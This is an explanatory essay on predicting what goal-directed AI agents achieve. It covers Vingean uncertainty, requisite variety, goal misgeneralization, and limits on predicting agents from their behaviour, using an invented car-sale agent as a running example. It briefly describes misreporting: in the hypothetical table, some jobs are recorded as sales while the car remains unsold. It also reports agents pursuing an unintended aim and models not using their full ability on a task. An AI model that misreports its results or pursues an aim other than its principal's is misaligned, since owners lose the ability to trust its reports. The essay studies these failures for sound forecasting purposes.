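# Predicting what goal-directed AI agents bring about through open channels

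## Knowing the result without knowing the moves

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions for the results it expects from them, and so acts differently when circumstances differ. People, chess programs, and the AI systems that now browse the web, send email and spend money for their users are all agents in this sense. An observer may have no idea what such an agent will do next and still have good grounds for predicting the outcome. This kind of prediction works well in a closed setting such as a board game. It is harder to say how well it works when the agent acts through the internet, general-purpose tools and other people, which matters in practice to anyone deciding whether to give such a system a task.

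### A driver, a chess champion and a dinner guest

The standard illustration comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction, but is confident enough of reaching the airport to rely on the ride when the flight is about to leave. The visitor would make the same prediction if the drive started on the other side of town, even though the turns would all be different.

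Prediction usually starts from the current state of things. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be next year needs to know where they are now, because the model runs forward from those positions step by step. The visitor doesn't need the starting position but does need, on Yudkowsky's account, to know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a drive, and knows the city. This last piece of knowledge is abstract, since one can know that a friend knows the streets without knowing the name of a single street.

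Yudkowsky's other example shows that the visitor is doing more than guessing vaguely at turns. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", while a weak amateur tries to guess both players' moves. The amateur can only pick the move that looks best to him, so in any given position he makes the same guess for Kasparov as for Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a forecast about how the game will end. He puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov than on draws or wins for Mr. G, and a loss by Kasparov would count against that forecast.

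The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same kind of forecast much earlier, in *True Believers* (1981), and called the method the intentional strategy. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. In Dennett's example, a telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. An observer hears her side of the call, which suggests that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner, and should pick up some wine. The observer predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a bag. Dennett says this success would look like magic to a Martian physicist who predicts the same event by tracking particles, and who has to calculate, among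 a vast number of other things, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

The bet on the dinner guest is "a bit risky", as Dennett concedes, because the car could break down. But the observer can make it from just one side of a phone call and a general idea of what people do when they have promised to come home.

### Why the moves stay hidden

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the other half of the problem in his fiction, because an author cannot write out the specific ideas of a character cleverer than the author. *Vingean uncertainty*, from the online encyclopedia Arbital, which has many articles on AI alignment, quotes him recalling his plan for a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell turned it down: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

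Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, the IBM program Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997, according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have predicted every move, although they knew the program was choosing moves to win.

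Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, recasts the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting some of them. In chess, for example, a player often has only one move that does not lose at once, and even in an ordinary position, as Dennett observes, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can beat chance, and that an observer may learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty" without being able to predict the steps.

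The restriction to complicated domains also matters. In noughts and crosses, any attentive adult knows the best replies, so a superintelligent opponent could not surprise them with a better move.

A reader's comment on Arbital's article objects, correctly, that Deep Blue is a program, so a person could in principle work out each of its moves with pencil and paper. But that person would be running Deep Blue very slowly rather than predicting it, and Arbital's claim covers only prediction without a machine's help. For a forecaster, the useful point is that in a complicated domain there is generally no way to find a stronger player's exact moves without a lot of computation.

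Arbital defines "Vingean uncertainty" as being unsure what a capable agent will do but confident of the result. As an observer's estimate of the agent's ability rises, the observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the result. Arbital uses the concept to reject the idea that we can know nothing about minds better than our own.

### The same forecasts, the opposite result

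A thought experiment on Arbital suggests that forecasts of an agent's moves do not determine the forecast of the result. An observer plays chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal option. RandomBlue is an imaginary program that draws each move at random from the probabilities the observer would have written down for Deep Blue in that position. The observer's forecast of the next move in any position is therefore the same for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

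The observer should also react to surprise in opposite ways with the two opponents. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should expect to do worse than before. Deep Blue rated that move above the observer's favorite, so it has probably found something the observer missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one, and the game should end sooner. Commentary on the Future of Life Institute's site makes the first point about AlphaGo, the Go program whose moves human professionals at times took for mistakes. When a player that strong passes over the move the observer thought best, the observer should revise their estimate of the moves. This reasoning requires an established record of strength, because a surprising move from a beginner is usually just a bad one.

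How badly RandomBlue plays depends on who makes the forecasts. In an earlier version of the idea, Yudkowsky used a player that draws its moves from his own guesses about Kasparov. A reader commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the probabilities himself, and guessed, without proof, that the randomized player would be extremely strong. A forecaster who had solved chess would put 100% on a right move every time, so drawing from the forecast would produce perfect play. The gap in strength between Deep Blue and RandomBlue therefore comes from the observer's ignorance of chess.

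### Ten forks

A smaller example, simple enough to calculate, shows what forecasts of individual moves leave out. A path forks left or right ten times, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes leads to the destination. One traveller tosses a coin at each fork, and another carries a map. An observer without a map gives left and right a 50% chance each at every fork for both travellers.

The coin-tosser arrives with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, while the navigator almost surely arrives. Even a navigator who misreads the map at one fork in a hundred and never turns back takes the right route with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

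The observer's fork-by-fork forecasts are equally good for both travellers. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a probability of X% happen X% of the time. At each fork the observer gives left and right 50% each, and exactly one of them happens, so ten of her twenty forecasts come true over the whole walk, whoever is walking. Arbital points out that the same method works in chess, where a forecaster can be well calibrated just by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% probability. The logarithmic measure of surprise is a stricter score, but it is also the same for both travellers, at one bit per fork and ten bits for the walk.

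Forecasting the route as a whole does not help either. Let *T* be the turns the traveller takes and *R* the right route. The observer gives every possible *T* a probability of 1/1,024 for both travellers, but the probability that *T* = *R* differs. It is 1/1,024 for the coin-tosser, whose turns have nothing to do with the right route, and close to 1 for the navigator, whose turns follow the right route whichever one it is. A list of probabilities for turns therefore leaves out how the choices depend on the goal. If the observer has a map, the forecast for each turn becomes nearly certain for the navigator and stays at 50% for the coin-tosser. The observer could then also walk the route unaided, which is Vinge's principle on a small scale.

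Unlike the observer of the forks, who doesn't know which route is right, the observer of a chess game can see the whole position and knows all the rules, and the moves determine the winner. With unlimited computing power, this observer could play out every continuation, multiply the move forecasts along each one, and find that together they describe RandomBlue. The observer would then have to revise the forecasts to describe Deep Blue. Real observers can't do this calculation, and Arbital attributes the whole effect to that limit, which it calls a lack of "logical omniscience", or knowledge of everything that follows from what one knows.

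One might still object that there is nothing special about goals here. A comment under *Belief in Intelligence* points out that nobody can calculate the path of a ball through a pinball machine, yet everybody knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asks whether gravity is therefore a genius. A later commenter has what seems to be the right answer. For the pinball, the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough: put them together and they yield the hole at the bottom. With Kasparov the observer's probabilities for the individual moves, put together, yield the wrong winner, and the observer has to add that Kasparov is playing to win. (Feedback, the correction of errors along the way, also helps to keep such results steady, and a thermostat has it without being a genius either.)

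### From the board to open channels

Three terms help apply these cases to AI agents. An action is a single step that the agent takes, such as a chess move, a message or a payment. The agent's aim is what its choices actually favour, which may differ from its instructions. An outcome class is a set of end states that we treat as one result. For example, "White wins" includes an enormous number of final positions. Dennett's stockbroker could order 500 shares with any of indefinitely many finger movements and tones of voice, and the effect on the market would be the same. A forecaster who names an outcome class assumes that such differences won't change the result.

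A channel is any route by which an agent's output affects the world. Deep Blue's moves were a narrow channel, because the rules of chess define every legal move and its effect on the position. An open channel has no fixed, known list of further effects. The sender of an email, for example, controls the words, but the reader may ignore them, forward them, pay an invoice or call a lawyer. An agent's reach is everything it can affect by using its channels, singly or in combination. In a rich domain, which is too large and irregular for us to search for the best strategies, nobody can list the agent's full reach.

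Suppose an owner tells an AI agent to sell a used car for at least $8,000 within 14 days, and gives it a web browser, an email account and a payments account. The outcome class is "sold for $8,000 or more by day 14". It includes a sale to a neighbour on the second day and a sale to a dealer on the last afternoon, but not a sale at $7,900. The owner cannot say which site the agent will advertise on, what it will write, or whom it will answer first. As in the airport example, the question is whether the owner can still count on the result, but the agent is less familiar than a human driver and its options are not limited to a fixed set of routes.

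To answer it, the owner needs to know the agent's aim, which might be a sale on honest terms or any record that looks like a sale. The owner also needs some evidence of how well the agent writes, bargains and recovers from a bad first week. The agent's combination of tools matters too, because with both a browser and a payments account it can do things it couldn't do with either alone, such as buy advertising. Finally, the owner needs to consider who or what will respond. The visitor on the way to the airport could mostly ignore this because traffic does not bargain, but the owner is dealing with buyers who do, rival sellers who can cut their prices, and a payment company that may freeze a transfer that looks like fraud.

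## Choosing what to forecast: the actions or the result

Before giving an agent a job, we can try to forecast its actions or the result. The result is often easier to forecast. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* found this unsurprising, because the same is true of any thermostat. If we set one to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature for as long as the system works, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. We can say only that the heating will run more at night than by day, and less during a party.

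According to the commenter, the thermostat, the driver and Kasparov all act to suit their circumstances, so an observer who doesn't know the circumstances can't know the actions. This is right about the thermostat and mostly right about the driver, but it doesn't quite fit Kasparov. Somebody with an hourly weather report and a guest list could predict the heater's switching quite well, because its rule is simple. But the observer of a chess game sees the whole position and still can't tell what Kasparov will play. So an agent's actions can be hard to predict because we don't know what it will run into, or because we couldn't work out the best response even if we did. With an AI agent that works online, we usually have both problems.

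### Steady results need varied actions

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby analyzes regulators such as thermostats quantitatively. He describes a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D first picks a row of a table. R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. R's goal is to get the same outcome every time.

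Ashby's argument requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, meaning that for a fixed action, different disturbances give different results. If R always picks the same column, there are as many different outcomes as D has moves. With two columns to choose from, R can at best halve that number, and with three, cut it to a third.

The rule is easier to use in bits. A set of *n* equally likely possibilities amounts to log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty, and entropy, written *H*, extends this measure to possibilities that are not equally likely. Ashby's law of requisite variety then becomes:

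*H*(outcome) ≥ *H*(disturbance) − *H*(action)

Suppose the weather lowers a room's temperature by 0 to 7 whole degrees, with all eight values equally likely, which is 3 bits of disturbance. A heater with one setting leaves eight possible temperatures, so all 3 bits reach the room. A heater with four settings, which add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees, can cancel every even drop exactly and leave the room one degree short on every odd drop. Two equally likely temperatures remain, which is 1 bit. By Ashby's law, no other four settings could do better, since four actions amount to at most 2 bits. A heater with eight settings, from 0 to 7 degrees, can cancel every drop and leave no variation.

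The variety has to be a response to the disturbance. A heater that switches on and off at random has plenty of variety but doesn't steady the temperature. Ashby's full formula accounts for this with an extra term, which adds back whatever uncertainty about the action remains once the disturbance is known.

Ashby also gives a practical test for a buyer comparing two water baths. The buyer runs each for a day under similar conditions and picks the one whose temperature record gives no clue to the heat or cold that reached it. Those clues are in the record of when the heating element switched on and off, so a forecaster who doesn't know the disturbances should expect to do badly at predicting a good regulator's actions.

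One of Ashby's exercises applies his law of requisite variety to a ship. The bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, and experience shows that this is normally enough to control the ship. The rudder orders carry about 5.6 bits per second and the engine orders about 0.6. The gusts, traffic and shoals the ship normally has to respond to therefore amount to at most about 6.3 bits per second.

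Some variation can be absorbed without any action. A tortoise's shell makes all sorts of bites and blows almost harmless, whereas a fencer without armour has to meet each thrust with a different parry. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short encyclopedia entry, calls the shell's kind of protection buffering and subtracts it as a constant, *K*, from the variation that the actions must absorb. In the room example, thick walls that make the eight kinds of weather feel like four provide 1 bit of buffering, so a heater with four settings could be enough.

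Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth overlook many phenomena that contradict it, and may miss other ways to design a controller. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he says the law owes nothing to experiment and only describes which arrangements of a table are possible. The remaining dispute is about how often real situations meet the condition about columns. A forecaster can check this in each case by asking whether the result would change with the circumstances if the agent always did the same thing.

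In the invented car sale, an agent that posts one standard advert and then waits will get results that rise and fall with the market. To sell nearly every car in time, an agent has to respond differently when a buyer drops out, when a rival undercuts the price, and when nobody replies. An owner who sees a very steady record of sales should therefore expect the agent's messages and prices to vary a lot between sales.

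### What the agent has to find out

A large stock of actions is no use to a regulator that can't tell which one the situation calls for. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what feedback can add:

Δ*H*(with feedback) ≤ Δ*H*(without feedback) + *I*(state; controller)

Here Δ*H* is the reduction in uncertainty about the system's state, and *I*, the mutual information, is the number of bits the controller has gathered about that state. Each of those bits allows at most one extra bit of reduction.

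In their example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely and the controller can't see which one the system is in, 1 bit of uncertainty remains whatever it does. A controller that can see the state flips every 1 and leaves every 0, so the system always ends at 0. It has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the system ends at 0 only 90% of the time. The sensor then provides about 0.53 bits of information, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

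In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define the term for control without feedback as the largest reduction that any fixed action could achieve from any starting distribution. If the controller in the example also had a button that set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it could get a perfectly predictable result without knowing anything about the state. Likewise, a shop that refunds every customer who complains will end each day with no open complaints, without having to find out whether any were justified. Before taking a steady result as evidence that an agent understands its surroundings, a forecaster should check whether the agent could have got the same result by doing one thing every time.

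A result with low uncertainty can also be a failure. An agent that never sells a car, for example, has a completely predictable result. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than a reduction in entropy.

A more recent result starts from the agent's policy, the full list of what it does in each state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who begins with no idea how the environment responds to actions and then learns the best policy for some goal. Learning the policy gives the observer *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions in each. This matches the walk with ten forks, where the list of correct turns contains ten bits about the map. The paper makes no claim about how an agent stores this information, or whether it has anything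 like a map inside.

These findings suggest that to predict each action in a complicated setting, a forecaster would need much of the information that the agent uses to choose it. To predict the result, the forecaster only needs good reason to think that the agent has that information or can get it, as the airport passenger does.

### What happens when someone adds a barrier

The point about putting the bounces together doesn't fully answer the pinball objection, that gravity also brings a ball to a known place. One reply in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* is to change the machine. If we raise or block the hole, we retrace the paths the ball could take and conclude that it will stop somewhere else. Another commenter remarks that gravity never takes water up a small rise to reach a longer drop on the other side. Drivers routinely do the equivalent of climbing that rise when they meet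 a closed road and head away from the airport for a few minutes in order to get there.

Alex Flint builds a whole definition on this kind of test. Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, every later step changes, but the program still arrives at the same answer, down to the last digit. (The range of starting points is narrower than Flint suggests. If the new guess is a negative number, the program as he wrote it settles on *minus* the square root of two.)

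By this definition, a ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system, although a weak one. It will still roll to the bottom if we push or move it, but a barrier will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, we should expect the robot to lift the ball over the barrier. Flint sees the difference as one of degree, because the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. Billiard balls don't qualify, because if we nudge one while they are moving, they will come to rest in a different arrangement. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't qualify either, because a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. *Defining optimization* takes a similar view of simple cases like the ball, which it calls "boring optimization".

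Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It uses the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one that occurred. The smaller this fraction, the more the outcome needs explaining. The score in bits is log₂(1/fraction). A walker who reaches the destination by the only right route out of 1,024 scores 10 bits. If eight of the routes led to equally good places, the score would be 7 bits.

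The pinball's score depends on which alternatives we assume. If the ball could equally well have stopped anywhere on the table, the bottom hole is an unlikely place and the score is high. If the alternatives are what balls do on sloping tables, the score is close to zero. A coin-tosser who happens to arrive also scores the same 10 bits as a navigator, so we can't distinguish skill from luck using one outcome. We can with Flint's test, by moving the traveller to another starting point and seeing whether they still arrive.

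Yudkowsky's bits measure how demanding a result is, which will matter again in choosing an outcome class. Flint's account seems the better guide for deciding whether to rely on a result, because applying it means asking which disturbances the result would survive. A thermostat can keep a room warm in cold weather but not during a power cut, and we can know this without settling whether it is intelligent.

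Flint points out that adding the robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, since a tiny change to the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead. Gravity alone doesn't carry this risk. Any forecast about an agent depends on an assumption about its aim, and if that assumption is wrong, the forecast will be further off the better the agent is at overcoming barriers.

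### Reasoning from the rule of choice

We can forecast the pinball by following the process forward. The thermostat commenter expects Kasparov to beat strong players because he has a record of doing so. A new agent may have no record, and a modified agent's record may no longer apply. In either case, we can still reason from the rule the agent uses to choose.

The most precise work on this, *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), considers a program deciding whether to build a more capable successor. Vinge's principle implies that the program can't predict the successor's actions in detail. The paper argues that the standard model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected value, doesn't respect this limit. To calculate the value of building the successor, the program would have to work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation,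 and so do all of the successor's thinking itself.

An alternative uses formal proofs. Suppose that a program's successor takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. The original program then tries to prove a general statement: for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is safe. The successor's actions appear only inside the quantifier "for every", so the original program doesn't have to show that the successor will take a particular action, such as action 17, and that this action is safe.

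This proof has a gap, though. The rule guarantees that the successor has *proved* that *b* is safe, but the first program needs to conclude that *b* *is* safe. To do so, it has to be able to infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor has proved it. If both programs use the same proof system, a result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents this in general. A consistent system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The first program could avoid the problem by building a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Researchers have found partial ways round the obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real agents to act on formal proofs alone.

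Human forecasters don't need formal proofs, but their arguments often have the same gap. Suppose the car-selling agent hands over the documents only after confirming that the money has arrived. The owner would like to conclude that nobody will get the car without paying, but that follows only if the confirmation is reliable. If the agent accepts a forged bank email as confirmation, it can follow its rule perfectly and still give the car away.

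In the sense used in Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023), seeing something as an agent means, roughly, trusting its choices over one's own for reaching a given goal. This seems paradoxical at first, because the agent will choose one of the available actions, and its choice can't be better than every action we could name if it is one of them.

For example, a strong chess player might have four possible moves, exactly one of which wins. An observer who doesn't know which one gives each move a 25% chance of being the winner. The player finds the winning move 95% of the time, so whatever move the player picks has a 95% chance of winning, even though the observer can't name a move with more than a 25% chance. If the player picks the third move, the observer's estimate for that move rises from 25% to 95%, because the choice is evidence about which move wins. An observer who already knew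 the winning move would gain nothing by letting the player choose, so how far to trust an agent depends on what the observer knows as well as on the agent.

This kind of trust is always relative to a goal. We can be sure that an opponent will choose better moves than we could, and regret it because those moves serve the opponent's goal rather than ours.

### Writing a forecast that someone can check

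A forecast of a result is only useful if people can later agree on whether it came true. *Defining optimization* notes that any system can be made to look successful by declaring that whatever happened was the target all along. Forecasters can prevent this by fixing the outcome class in advance, with a deadline and a way to tell whether the result falls inside it. "The agent will do a good job of selling the car" has no clear outcome class, deadline or test. "By midnight on day 14, a buyer's payment of at least $8,000 will have cleared in the owner's bank account" is much better, because the owner's bank can settle it without asking the agent.

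The forecast also needs a probability, and past jobs are a natural place to get one. Suppose that the same invented agent has handled 200 similar car sales, with these results:

| Result | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for the target price or more, in time | 168 | 84% |
| Sold late or for too little | 20 | 10% |
| Not sold | 9 | 4.5% |
| Not sold, but with a record of a sale | 3 | 1.5% |

If the next car is like these, 84% is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the agent will meet the target. With 200 jobs, chance alone could easily shift the share by five percentage points either way. The table also includes only results that somebody noticed and wrote down. The last row is separate because those three jobs look like sales to anybody who checks only the agent's records.

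The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.84 scores (1 − 0.84)² = 0.0256 if the agent meets the target and (0 − 0.84)² = 0.7056 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

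If 84% of jobs meet the target, the forecast of 0.84 will score on average

0.84 × 0.0256 + 0.16 × 0.7056 = 0.1344,

which is clearly better than 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help. A forecast of 0.95 would average about 0.147, because the failures cost so much more. The rule rewards people for stating the probability that they actually believe. It needs many jobs to do so, however. If the next car doesn't sell, the person who said 0.5 will have the better score on that job, in spite of having the worse forecast. It also needs *new* jobs, since 0.84 was bound to do well on the same 200 sales that it came from.

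A forecaster can become more confident by widening the outcome class. The agent eventually sold 188 of the 200 cars at some price, so a forecaster can assign 94% to it selling the next one, and 100% to the car either selling or not selling. The average Brier score also improves, from 0.1344 for the original class to 0.0564 for "sold at all" and 0 for "sold or not sold", but the forecaster knows no more about the agent. Brier scores are therefore a fair comparison only between people who forecast the same thing.

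Predicting a wider class of outcomes gives less information. Before the job, there are about 0.63 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent will meet the target, about 0.33 bits about whether it will sell the car at all, and none about whether the car will either sell or not sell. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point about the claim that nature "optimizes" for disorder. If you are 99.9999% sure that the outcome will fall in a class that contains 99.9999% of all possible states, you know nothing about the outcome.

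A high-confidence forecast can still be a reason to use the agent, depending on how likely the result would have been without it. Suppose, to add to the invented figures, that half of owners who sell similar cars themselves meet the same target and 93% eventually sell. The agent's 84% on the narrow class is then a real reason to use it, but its 94% on the wide class is hardly one, because it is only one point higher than the owners' own rate.

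How narrow the class should be depends on what the forecast is for. An owner who has to pay an $8,000 deposit on day 15 needs a forecast of the price and the date, and the extra ten points of confidence in "sold at all" don't help. An owner who just wants the car out of the driveway can use the wider class. Neither should settle for "the agent will report a sale", although it would be the easiest class to check. If the agent's records also include the late and cheap sales, that class covers 191 of the 200 jobs (95.5%), including three in which the car is still in the driveway.

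## Working out what the agent is aiming at

The airport passenger hardly has to think about the driver's aim, because friends who offer lifts nearly always want their passengers to catch the flight. The owner of an AI agent has to infer its aim from the instruction it was given, its training reward, its past behaviour, and how it responds when someone disturbs the situation, and any of these can suggest the wrong aim.

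### The instruction

The instruction is the easiest evidence to get, and developers train these systems to follow instructions. But it only shows what the *user* wanted. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal that the user sets. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10% each time, so the sensible approach was to measure each block repeatedly and then stack the two tallest.

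The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone. From those results, they worked out how tall a tower the model could build if it used its measuring skill fully, and then calculated:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

For example, suppose random stacking reaches a height of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by using all the skill it has.

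Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Prompts that encouraged them helped only somewhat. The tests date from spring 2025, and the scores may not apply to today's much stronger models. Forecasters can't assume that an agent will try as hard as an instruction suggests, even if it understands the instruction and has the skill to carry it out.

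### The training signal

Training looks like better evidence of the agent's aim, because it shapes the agent's choices directly. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned reward more likely, but two different aims can earn the same reward.

The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Only the coin gave any reward, but agents could earn it equally well by aiming for the coin or by aiming to go right. When the team put the coin in random places in new levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

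The team calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a different aim from the one its trainers intended. The reward was correct. Another of their agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

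The agents became much better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) claims that a different algorithm generalized correctly after practising on the new levels without any reward information. But a trainer can add the right variety only after realizing that two aims that fit the training levels equally well might lead to different behavior elsewhere. These experiments used small game-playing networks, so we can't use them to estimate how often today's agents learn the wrong aim, but they do show that an agent can learn one despite a correct reward and an excellent training record.

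Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is strong evidence that the wall was not its aim. However, the trained system also included a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and were not discernibly affected by whether a coin was in view. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different wrong aims. A test like this can also only check aims that somebody has thought of, and "move right" could be a stand-in for something else.

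### What past behaviour can rule out

Even if an agent is good at its job, we have watched it for a long time, and we know what it is trying to maximize, we might still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves exactly when we can make that prediction.

The observer treats the agent as if it had a causal model of the world, which represents what affects what, and always took the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can't see the model but has data on the results of every available action in the familiar environment. The observer also assumes that the agent is *grounded* there, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each action.

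Causal models that fit the same data can predict different effects of an intervention. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action because it isn't the best action in any model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one action.

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure also matters. There are five equally common types of patient, but the AI and the observer can't see anybody's type, only the blood pressure, the treatment and the result.

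| Hidden type (20% each) | Good blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Now suppose every patient also gets a second drug, which makes their blood pressure good. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. But nobody has seen the other 60% with good blood pressure, so the AI's model could predict anything for them.

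The preference gap is the recovery rate that the AI expects from one treatment minus the rate it expects from the other. In the worst case for B, the AI thinks that all of the unfamiliar 60% would recover with A and none with B. It then expects 40% to recover with B and 20% + 60% = 80% with A, a gap of −0.4. The paper's formula gives the same answer. It adds the share of patients who have good blood pressure and recover with B to the share who have good blood pressure and *don't* recover with A, and subtracts 1:

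0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

The worst case for A is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's worst case is above zero. Neither worst case is, so the AI could prefer either treatment, even though it knows exactly how both have worked so far.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers the general case, where the agent may also have some information about the case in front of it, such as the patient's age. For each action, let *k* be the share of familiar cases that match this information and already meet the new condition. Let *s* be the part of *k* that succeeded, and *u* the share of all cases that didn't meet the condition. The observer can rule out action 2 if and only if there is some action 1 for which

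s₁ / (k₁ + u₁) > (s₂ + u₂) / (k₂ + u₂)

The left side is the lowest success rate that action 1 could have in the new situation, and the right side is the highest that action 2 could have. (For results that come in degrees, *s* adds up the utilities instead of counting successes.) In the medical example there is no extra information, so *k* + *u* = 1 and the condition reduces to the sum above.

The "only if" holds because, whenever the inequality fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that both fit everything the observer has seen but imply different preferred actions. Neither a longer record of the same kind nor a cleverer analysis can then show which action the agent prefers.

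The forecast improves a great deal if the new condition was already common. Suppose that 90% of the familiar patients had good blood pressure, and that 90% of those recovered with B but only 20% with A. The worst case for B is then

0.81 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.53

This is above zero, so the observer can rule out A. With only two treatments, that also settles what the AI will do.

More generally, suppose that a share *p* of familiar cases met the condition under both treatments. B's worst case is then *p* times the difference between the two recovery rates, minus (1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.4, this is at most 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, even if B cured everyone with good blood pressure and A cured nobody. Without extra information, past behaviour can rule out a treatment only if the condition held in more than half of the familiar cases.

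### What weaker assumptions cost

Real agents won't meet these assumptions exactly. Bellot and colleagues relax some of them and calculate how the medical example changes. A value of −1 means the observer knows nothing about the AI's preference.

| What the observer assumes | Worst case for B | Worst case for A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probabilities are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
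| It has a proxy aim, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It has a proxy aim with an unknown link to recovery | −1 | −1 |
| Blood pressure will work differently, in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The team estimated the second row by random sampling. Shifting the probabilities as unfavourably as the assumption allows gives slightly lower values, −0.6 and −0.9.

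The observer couldn't rule out either treatment even under the strictest assumption, so the version with 90% is a better test of how these relaxations affect a good forecast. If the AI's probabilities may be off by 0.1, B's worst case falls from 0.53 to 0.71 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.33, and the observer can still rule out A. The observer can also rule out A if the AI reliably rejects a treatment only when the other looks better by some margin, as long as that margin is below 0.53.

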